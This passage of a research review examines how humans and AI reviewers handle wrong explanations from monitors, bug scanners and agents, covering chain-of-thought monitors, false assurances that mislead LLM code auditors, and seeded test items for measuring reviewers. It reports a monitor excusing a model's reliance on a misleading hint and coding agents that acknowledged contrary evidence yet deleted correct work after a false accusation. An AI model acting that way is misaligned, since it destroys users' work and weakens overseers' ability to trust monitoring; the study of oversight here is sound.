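An earlier method, MoME, has a similar gap. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents it for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitor must write a report stating the type of misbehaviour, its severity, the evidence, a rationale and a confidence score. The researchers collected reports from two monitors, one that flagged too much and one that flagged too little. They then paired reports on the same reasoning and trained a small model to prefer the one that judged it correctly over the one that didn't.

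A report counted as correct if the monitor flagged a model that had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, or didn't flag a model that had kept its original answer. The method as described doesn't test the rationale separately, so training could reward a report with the right verdict but a wrong rationale.

The final score combines missed cases and false alarms, and doesn't measure whether the rationales are true either. Yang, Wu and colleagues report that the trained monitor scored highest on six of eight types of hint. But when their published scores are averaged over the four sets of questions, it beats the untrained version of the same model on only four types. The untrained model's average over all eight types is slightly higher (84.6 compared with 83.4), mainly because training made the monitor much worse on hints that offered unauthorised information.

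Their paper also gives an example of a monitor explaining away misbehaviour. A model wrote openly that it was relying on a misleading hint in the question's metadata, and the monitor classed this as a reasonable use of the information. A reviewer would have to read the model's reasoning to discover the mistake, but reviewers who are shown only flagged cases would normally never see it.

Work on fraud detection suggests measuring reliance on verdicts separately from reliance on explanations. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's output and write a justification for doing so. Coherent justifications led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

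### Developers who oversee agents

Interviews show how people oversee AI outside experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who use AI agents at work, 12 of them every day. The developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs and review the results afterwards. Only the final review resembles what participants did in the fact-checking experiments.

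The developers found it hard to review code written by agents, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. With that shortcut, they would miss the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is understandable when they supervise agents on several projects, but it also means they may welcome a convincing explanation as a reason to stop checking.

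Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all had chosen to use agents regularly. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. The interviews describe habits but can't show how often these developers accepted a false explanation.

### Applying the results to monitor flags

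Fact-checkers can look at evidence without knowing what the AI concluded, but a person who opens a monitor's flag already knows that something was flagged as suspicious. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, wrong AI judgements did no significant harm when shown alone, but they did when shown with reasoning or a confidence score. A MoME report contains all three, so it could well encourage over-reliance, even though it also includes evidence.

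Unlike a web page, which can be false, a genuine quotation from a transcript reliably shows what the agent wrote. But it may leave out context that changes its meaning, such as an earlier instruction from the user that permitted the action. The monitor also chooses quotations to support its verdict, whereas the search program in the CSIRO experiment chose paragraphs by matching words, regardless of which side they supported. A reviewer who reads only a monitor's quotations therefore has less protection than the people who caught about 81% of wrong answers.

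Explanations had little effect on simple answers in that experiment, and they may also have little effect on simple flags. A reviewer can quickly check a claim that an agent deleted a file. But a claim that the agent deleted it to hide a mistake depends on what the agent knew and did over many steps, so it is more like the complex answers that people often misjudged when given explanations.

How often the AI is wrong also matters. Its answers were wrong about 30% of the time in the CSIRO experiment and 40% of the time on Jain and colleagues' harder sentences. When a monitor looks for rare misbehaviour, most of its flags may be wrong, even after filtering. Reviewers may then dismiss a real incident because the monitor gave a bad reason for flagging it. The fact-checking experiments show little about how often that would happen, because they did not pair correct verdicts with explanations known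 to be false.

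## Experiments in which an AI model is the reviewer

Some teams use a second AI model to filter a scanner's reports because people can't keep up with them all. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from a static analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alarm, so the 328 that were false would take 55 to 109 hours. Methods that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, and none of the methods tested cost more than about 12 cents per alarm.

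An AI reviewer can discard a real bug for a plausible reason that nobody reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI filters on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which pointed to confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40, depending on the method.

In one driver, the code rejects any number above 16, then cuts the number from 64 bits to 32 and uses it to limit a loop that writes to a list. If a user enters −(2<sup>32</sup> − 17), the number passes the check because it is negative, then becomes 17 when it is cut to 32 bits, and the loop writes past the end of the list. The check seems to make the loop safe, and an earlier AI filter and a manual review had both overlooked the bug.

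Li, Zhou and colleagues propose a system in which the model only prepares the flagged code for a precise static analyser, which makes the decision. With GPT-5.5, this system kept all 40 bugs, whereas the AI filters hid some of them. The filters' overall accuracy was still 2 to 5.5 points higher, because they removed more false alarms.

### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao tested how AI reviewers respond to a tool's false claims. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its patched version. Their own static analyser wrote notes stating which checks protect each risky operation, such as reading from an array, and which are missing. The model read the function and the notes, reasoned step by step, and called the function vulnerable or safe.

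The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs and six evidence conditions:

| Notes shown to the model | Versions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | The function only |
| All true notes | Both | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant true notes | Both | Operations that the patch affects |
| Irrelevant true notes | Both | Concerns about other operations |
| False assurances | Vulnerable | Claims that the missing check exists |
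| False alarms | Patched | Claims that an existing check is missing or doesn't protect the operation |

For example, one vulnerable function does not reject negative values of a variable called `pps_id`. According to the false assurance, line 12 checks for them, but line 12 contains only `return -1;`. A reader could refute any of the false notes by reading the function's code.

Any note, true or false, might change a model's verdict by drawing attention to a particular line, so Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same functions. They also counted how often a model's answer disputed a false note, which is close to a detection rate.

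| Model | Accuracy on vulnerable code: true notes → false assurances | Accuracy on patched code: true notes → false alarms | False assurances disputed | False alarms disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% | 45% | 36% |

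False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes increased it. Models wrongly told that a check was missing usually went to the line, found the check and cleared the function, while models wrongly told that a check was present often repeated the claim and moved on. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points compared with no notes.

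The dispute rates in the table come from a keyword search that misses about a quarter of disputes. After correcting for this, Liu and Gao estimate that models rejected 43 to 50% of false assurances and 70 to 81% of false alarms.

The models could have caught more of the false assurances. When deepseek-chat had to check each claim by itself, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also refuted 45% of the true concerns, and only 2% of the true assurances. So some of its success against false alarms came from its tendency to reject alarms, true or false, which would be harmful in a filter that has to preserve real findings.

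### Allowing for a model's leanings

A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will find most real vulnerabilities whatever the notes claim, so its accuracy hides how much the notes influence it. For instance, qwen-plus seemed immune to false assurances in the main comparison but lost 11 points to them on a later set of functions. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes move a model's verdicts towards what the notes claim:

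- The assurance shift is the increase in the share of vulnerable functions called safe when false assurances replace true notes.
- The alarm shift is the increase in the share of patched functions called vulnerable when false alarms replace true notes.
- The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift.

Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable functions and calls 30 of them safe when given true notes and 41 safe when given false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.11. It also reviews 100 patched functions and calls 50 of them vulnerable when given true notes and 45 vulnerable when given false alarms, so its alarm shift is −0.05. The asymmetry is 0.11 − (−0.05) = 0.16. If the model had followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry would be zero.

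Liu and Gao developed this measure on the four models in the table, then wrote down their prediction before testing the other seven. The mean asymmetry for those seven was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six had a positive asymmetry. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions vulnerable, and neither kind of false note had much effect on it.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

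Changes to the prompt did not reliably stop false assurances from misleading the model. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note helped less. Printing the cited line beside the note made no difference, even though the line contradicted the note.

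Checking the claims in a separate call before the audit worked better. The model checks every claim against the code, quotes the deciding lines, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit then runs with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = .002) and did not lower it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained 6 points under false assurances and lost 5 points on vulnerable functions with true notes, but neither change was significant.

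The 12-point gain may overstate how much the method would help in practice. It is larger than the loss it was meant to repair, since false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy on the same test set by only about 6 points compared with true notes. The false assurances all concerned checks missing from vulnerable code, so marking one as refuted also showed the model where to look for the bug, whereas a real analyser's mistakes would often be elsewhere.

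### Cues from outside the code

AI reviewers also respond to information that doesn't describe the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same functions with different statements about the author, the task or an earlier scan. All eight changed some of their verdicts. When told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, but also 32 points more of the patched ones. GPT-5.2, by contrast, flagged fewer functions.

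Across models and cues, correct detections and false alarms rose and fell together, by almost the same amount. The cues changed how readily models flagged code but did not make them better at recognising vulnerabilities. Liu and Gao found a different pattern because their notes contained specific claims that a model could check, and models checked warnings more often than assurances.

Shahriar and colleagues regard the extra false alarms as evidence of bias, since a closer look at safe code should find nothing. But a reviewer can reasonably be more suspicious of code that a scanner has flagged, and if unsure, will then raise more false alarms too. The models' stated reasons are stronger evidence of bias. GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerabilities until the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer. It then flagged all nine, but identified the actual defect in only two and part of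 it in another two. In one of the other cases, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a pointer problem that didn't exist.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a right verdict with a wrong reason. The researchers asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, and varied the explanation while keeping the answer the same. With a plain supporting explanation, the models rejected 30% of wrong answers instead of 42%, and 13% of correct answers instead of 23%, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. People who saw AI explanations in the CSIRO fact-checking experiment showed the same pattern.

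When the explanation belonged to a different question, models rejected correct answers much more often, about 54% of the time. An AI filter that behaved this way would discard many real bugs because their explanations were wrong, as some developers do. It would at least be reacting to the mismatch, but these mismatches were easier to spot than an explanation that names the wrong line, because the explanations were about a different image and question.

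In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write a deliberately flawed reason for a correct answer and then judge their own work. The models averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, so newer models aren't always better at this. A low score could also mean that the model failed to write a flawed reason.

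### An AI jury that passed a wrong analysis

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge vulnerability analyses by other models. The jury saw the code, the analysis and a reference answer. In one case, an analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, so copying the string would overflow it. All three models accepted this, but a human reviewer and an independent expert judged it wrong. The functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character, so the copies fit in the reserved memory.

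For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") for 42% of 59 analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Li, Ma and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 between the two humans and about 0.15 between the jury and either human.

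Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It called 27 partially correct and 3 fully correct. It also gave less than full marks to 44 of the 102 analyses that humans considered correct, so the low agreement reflects excessive harshness as well as excessive leniency.

The sample is small, and Li, Ma and colleagues deliberately chose cases that overrepresent the jury's errors, so the jury probably errs less often on ordinary work. A second jury, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, was somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest, though Google's model often returned no usable vote. Mixing vendors makes sense if their models make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models from those companies overlapped by only 16 to 21%.

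AI judges have done better in experiments that gave them a correct version to compare against. *Solver to System* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge models' reasons for calling simulation code invalid, and the judge largely agreed with a human expert on 20 examples. It had a valid version of the same code and a note about the expected symptom. Mahmud's judges had the correct circuit module. An AI filter reviewing a new finding has no such help. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, a judge without an answer key missed about 87% of the errors that fixed rules had reported.

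An AI judge's ratings also depend on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why an AI system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84 to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that pointed to a change that would get the request approved from those that didn't. When asked directly whether the change would get the request approved, two of the three models distinguished them very well. For a scanner's finding, the equivalent question is whether the repair the explanation implies would remove the bug.

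### Agents that act on a false accusation

Coding agents often receive a complaint and change the code without waiting for a person. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which someone or something falsely blames correct work for a later problem. The agent has evidence that supports the work, but it can't reach the system with the facts that would settle the matter. It should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

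Agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48% with GPT-5.6-Sol and 60% with MiniMax-M2.7. Noticing that an explanation was doubtful did not always stop them from acting on it. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, then deleted it anyway. In about 12% of all its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence supporting the work and then damaged it.

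These results seem to conflict with Liu and Gao's finding that false alarms do little harm. The results probably differ because a model could disprove Liu and Gao's alarms by reading the function, whereas Mao and colleagues made sure that no local check could settle the accusation. An alarm that depends on code the model can't see is more like Mao and colleagues' accusation.

In tests with two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. But all the accusations were false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have had a perfect score. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one model, when given rules telling it to stand firm, left the code unchanged after 54 to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. In a different method, the agent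 wrote down what its tests had confirmed, and only then read the complaint. This reduced unnecessary edits by 38 to 60%, and the same model still tried to fix all 11 valid bugs.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Liu and Gao compare a model's acceptance of false assurances with human automation bias. They also had the model give a verdict before it saw the notes, a technique that reduces over-reliance in people. This made true notes more useful but gave little protection against false assurances.

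The causes may differ between people and AI models. Research on people often attributes automation bias to limited attention, time pressure and trust built up through experience. Liu and Gao's models audited each function without memory of earlier ones, so the experiment can't show whether a long run of good findings makes an AI reviewer careless, or whether frequent false alarms teach it to ignore alarms. Liu and Gao based their explanation of why models check alarms but accept assurances on reading the models' answers, and they acknowledge that training models to agree with users could also explain this behavior. Automation bias is therefore only an analogy for what happens inside the model, and a remedy that works on AI reviewers needs separate testing on people.

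A second model adds the most protection when it catches errors that people miss. None of these experiments had human reviewers check the findings that a model had already filtered, so they don't show which wrong explanations would get past both. The bug in the Android driver shows that the same plausible reason can mislead both a model and a person.

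## Making wrong explanations easier to catch, and measuring the result

Checking an AI's explanation is only worthwhile if it takes less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of over-reliance on this idea. Someone who receives an AI's answer can solve the problem alone, check the answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem.

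### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI and then had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

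The drawn route made no measurable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted an improvement on the medium maze, so their account explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

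Other participants received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. They accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The colour change was possible because the computer had a record of where the route went wrong. A scanner has no such record of its own false statements, but a separate program can catch some of them, as VERA did by comparing structured reasoning records with the code.

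When 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents each, they also accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. Over-reliance is therefore partly a choice about effort, and a team that judges reviewers by how many alerts they close gives them an incentive not to check.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, seem to have found the opposite, that explanations helped on easy decisions but not hard ones. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose the profession of the person described from a list of five, with an AI's suggestion. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. With highlights, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared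 as the biographies became harder and may have reversed on the hardest. This change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = .039), but when Zhang and colleagues compared each group with people's unaided answers, neither group did significantly better than the other.

The tasks in the two experiments were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer, and a drawn route makes that answer easy to confirm. A hard biography is short but could fit two professions, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show whether someone is a physician or a surgeon. A scanner's report that user input passes through a dozen files to a dangerous call resembles the large maze, so links to each step could save a reviewer most of the work. A monitor's report that an agent deleted a file to hide a mistake is more like the hard biography.

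Neither experiment tested wrong reasons for right answers. In the mazes, a route through a wall always meant the suggested exit was wrong, so participants could safely reject the answer when they saw a bad explanation. A reviewer who applied the same rule to `evict_entry` would dismiss a real bug.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who already have an opinion can compare it with the tool's explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of encouraging people to form one. These "cognitive forcing functions" interrupt a quick decision and prompt people to think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI that was correct for 75% of the meals offered suggestions with explanations.

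In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
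| Same as the AI when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, so the forcing steps probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

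The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. They also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more. With the forcing designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2%. The improvement for everyone else was smaller and not significant.

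To catch wrong explanations of security findings, reviewers need to write down the cause of the vulnerability before they see the tool's explanation. If they decide only whether a function is vulnerable, and the tool's verdict is right, they will agree with it and have no reason to doubt the explanation. A reviewer who had written that `evict_entry` reads the name on line 16 after releasing it on line 13 would notice that the tool's explanation gives line 12 as the cause. But working out the cause first takes nearly as long as reviewing the code without the tool, so a team might do it only for serious findings. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict, which helped some of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, would take less time.

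### Requiring the tool to name the flaw

A tool can also do more of the checking before it reports anything. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRGuard, which reviews pull requests for security flaws. A language model first proposes a specific vulnerability. In a separate call, the model tests each claim the vulnerability depends on, such as whether an attacker controls the input. PRGuard blocks the pull request only if the project's code supports the whole argument, and posts a comment if part of the argument is incomplete. Checking claims separately also helped one of Liu and Gao's AI reviewers.

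Missing safeguards are especially hard to document because there is no faulty line to quote. PRGuard has to show that a dangerous operation lacks a check and explain why the project needs one, for example by pointing to a similar function that has the check.

Chen and colleagues scored the verdict, the named vulnerability and the supporting evidence separately. In one of their cases, a new feature let users resume a saved run by sending its identifier, but the code never checked that the run belonged to the user's project. CodeRabbit, the commercial review bot, blocked the pull request because of how a web page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would leave every project's saved runs exposed.

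The main comparison covered 31 vulnerable pull requests. PRGuard used the model DeepSeek v4-pro:

| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| 14 with a missing safeguard | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 that PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

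The 14 cases with a missing safeguard overlap with those in the last two rows. CodeRabbit's results for the 19 cases are its totals minus its results on the other 12.

CodeRabbit gave the wrong reason for 8 of its 24 correct blocks. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all eight as correct and ranked CodeRabbit slightly ahead of PRGuard.

The table is weaker evidence that PRGuard is the better tool. An earlier run of PRGuard with GPT-5.5 had found the 12 discovered flaws, so those 12 include none that PRGuard missed in that run. Chen and colleagues ran the DeepSeek version separately, but it has the same design. On the other 19 cases, each tool named 12 flaws, so PRGuard's whole lead in naming flaws comes from the cases that PRGuard had found. On those 19 cases, CodeRabbit blocked the pull request and supported its diagnosis with evidence for all 12 flaws it named, while PRGuard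 did both for only nine.

The method did improve the evidence. Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that saw only the changed lines, using the same 19 cases. With GPT-5.5, the full system named 14 flaws, up from 13, and supported 12 with correct evidence, up from 6. With DeepSeek, it named 12, up from 10, and supported 10 with correct evidence, up from 6. The two versions differed in several features, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Better evidence should make a diagnosis easier for a person to check, but the experiment had no human reviewers.

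The median review time in each test group was between 79 and 167 seconds. PRGuard blocked four or five of 50 pull requests that contained a complete fix, depending on the model, and a second run changed the verdict in up to a quarter of cases.

Letting an agent search the whole project freely didn't solve the problem in a small test. Chen and colleagues tested a Codex agent on three flaws that it could find only by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. The agent blocked the pull request in four of six runs but never named the flaw.

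### Making an agent's work easier to inspect

When an AI agent has finished a long task, a reviewer may have to read a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps and its reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

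The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each one to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick marks each requirement the agent reported meeting. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four results with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the results were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
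|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The 4-point rise in accuracy amounts to two extra correct judgements out of 48. Both came from accepting good results that participants had rejected with the old interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The time saving is uncertain, because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change.

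The rise in confidence is more worrying. The researchers made the ticks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so the interface showed a green tick even where that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met. Participants often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with screenshots but missed an error in another step. Some accepted wrong results because the agent's plan seemed reasonable. A list of checks can make a false explanation more convincing if only the agent has done the checking.

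### What a working demonstration proves

A proof of concept is a program or series of steps that triggers a flaw. It is strong evidence for the tool's verdict that the flaw exists, because the reviewer can watch the failure happen. But it doesn't necessarily support the tool's stated cause, because different causes can produce the same failure.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the saved-run flaw by having a user in one project resume a run from another. The permission check ran but looked only at the web address, and the code that fetched the run ignored which project the run belonged to. A broken login check or a permission check that never ran could have produced the same result, so a developer who saw only the demonstration could easily repair the wrong check.

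To test a cause, a reviewer needs a case in which the competing explanations predict different results. For `evict_entry`, calling the function on an entry with two users provides one:

| Users before the call | If the tool's explanation were true | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| One | Invalid read at line 12 | Invalid read at line 16 |
| Two | Invalid read at line 12 | No invalid read |

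With one user, the program may crash under either explanation, so a crash proves only that the function is unsafe. With two users, the count never reaches zero and nothing releases the entry. If a memory checker reports no invalid read, the tool's explanation is wrong.

Rerunning the demonstration after a repair can also disprove an explanation, but it can't confirm one. If the developer moves the `cache_remove` call and the demonstration still works, the explanation is wrong. If the demonstration stops working, the explanation could still be wrong. For example, deleting the log message on line 16 would prevent the invalid read whatever the developer believed about `cache_remove`.

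Dissanayake and colleagues argue that people overseeing agents need help noticing when their evidence is too weak for the conclusion they want to draw, because reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. A review form could help by including a field for the result that would have proved the stated cause wrong.

### How many wrong reasons get through

Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 findings and 80% of its verdicts are correct. Lu and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. If reviewers identify 40% of wrong explanations, the number of true findings that pass with an unnoticed wrong reason is:

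1,000 × 0.80 × 0.303 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 145

Of the 800 real defects, about 242 come with a wrong explanation. Reviewers notice the error in about 97 of these, and may then dismiss some of those defects as false alarms.

The 80% and the 40% are assumptions. The second is close to the 41% of wrong answers that people with AI explanations caught in the CSIRO experiment, but those were wrong answers about news articles. The 30.3% comes mostly from older models and isn't limited to code that a model flagged, and the rate in Mahmud's audit was only 6%. The result changes a great deal with these numbers:

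| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason | Missed if reviewers detect 40% | Missed if reviewers detect 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3% | 145 | 48 |
| 6% | 29 | 10 |

An organisation can estimate how often its automated safety tools give wrong explanations by having experts audit a sample of its own findings. To estimate how often reviewers notice the errors, it has to show them explanations that it knows to be wrong.

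### Seeding at airport checkpoints

Airports have measured their security staff in this way for decades. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-rays of weapons and bombs to some of the X-rays of passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of the bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The hit rate is the share of inserted threats that a screener catches. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate is too low have to take more training.

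Seeding is also meant to improve performance. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and a screener may never see a real bomb at work. Inserted images let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback that the job otherwise lacks. However, the airport studies described here didn't compare screeners with and without inserted images, so they are better evidence of how well screeners detect threats than of whether seeding improves their detection.

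The largest of these studies, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, found that the scores do reflect real ability. It analysed 1,199,838 inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on inserted images did better in the covert tests.

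Inserted threats have to be hard enough to separate good screeners from poor ones. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that nearly all cabin-baggage screeners caught most of the threats in a standard set. The small differences between them were mostly noise, as their scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. With a harder set of images for checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

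Hofer and Schwaninger also found that some screeners raised far more alarms than others when no inserted threat was present. Among cabin-baggage screeners, the rate ranged from 0 to 19%. A screener who presses the button often will catch more threats without being better at recognising them. Half of the checked-baggage images were therefore harmless, so that the researchers could measure false alarms too.

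Unrealistic images are another problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images and judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked out of place or because no attacker would leave it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such images are usually easier to spot than real threats, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch.

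### Designing seeded findings

A seeded item for code review needs a real bug with a known cause and a believable wrong explanation. The most realistic wrong explanations are those the tool has already produced and experts have rejected. An invented explanation that mentions a variable missing from the function would be too easy to spot.

Reviewers also need a way to accept a verdict while rejecting its explanation. Otherwise, a dismissal could mean either that they noticed the wrong explanation or that they mistook unsafe code for safe. Some seeded items should have correct explanations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. After each answer, the system should reveal the true cause before anyone changes the code, just as screeners have to inspect the real bag again.

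Feedback and consequences might also make reviewers check more carefully, as the larger bonus did in the maze experiment. But reviewers who know that many findings are seeded may be more suspicious than usual, and the measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

### How many seeded items to use

A detection rate from a small number of seeded items is very uncertain. If a reviewer sees *n* independent items and detects a share *p* of them, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is:

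margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. With 96 items, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 96), or 10 percentage points. With 20 items, it is about 22 points, so a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true rate between 28% and 72%.

Buser and colleagues also recommend about 100 inserted images per screener, but for a different reason. They wanted to rank screeners reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7 when the average hit rate was below 90%. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of:

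*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 images, and 0.9 requires about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. The numbers for code reviewers could be quite different, because they depend on how much the reviewers differ from one another.

Screeners see enough bags to reach these totals, but code reviewers may not. If 2.9% of findings were seeded, the target rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a reviewer would have to review about 3,300 findings to see 96 seeded ones. At 10 minutes per finding, the low end of the range Tencent developers reported, the review would take about 550 hours. Seeding 10% of findings would cut this to 160 hours, but reviewers would also be more likely to notice a pattern of wrong explanations.

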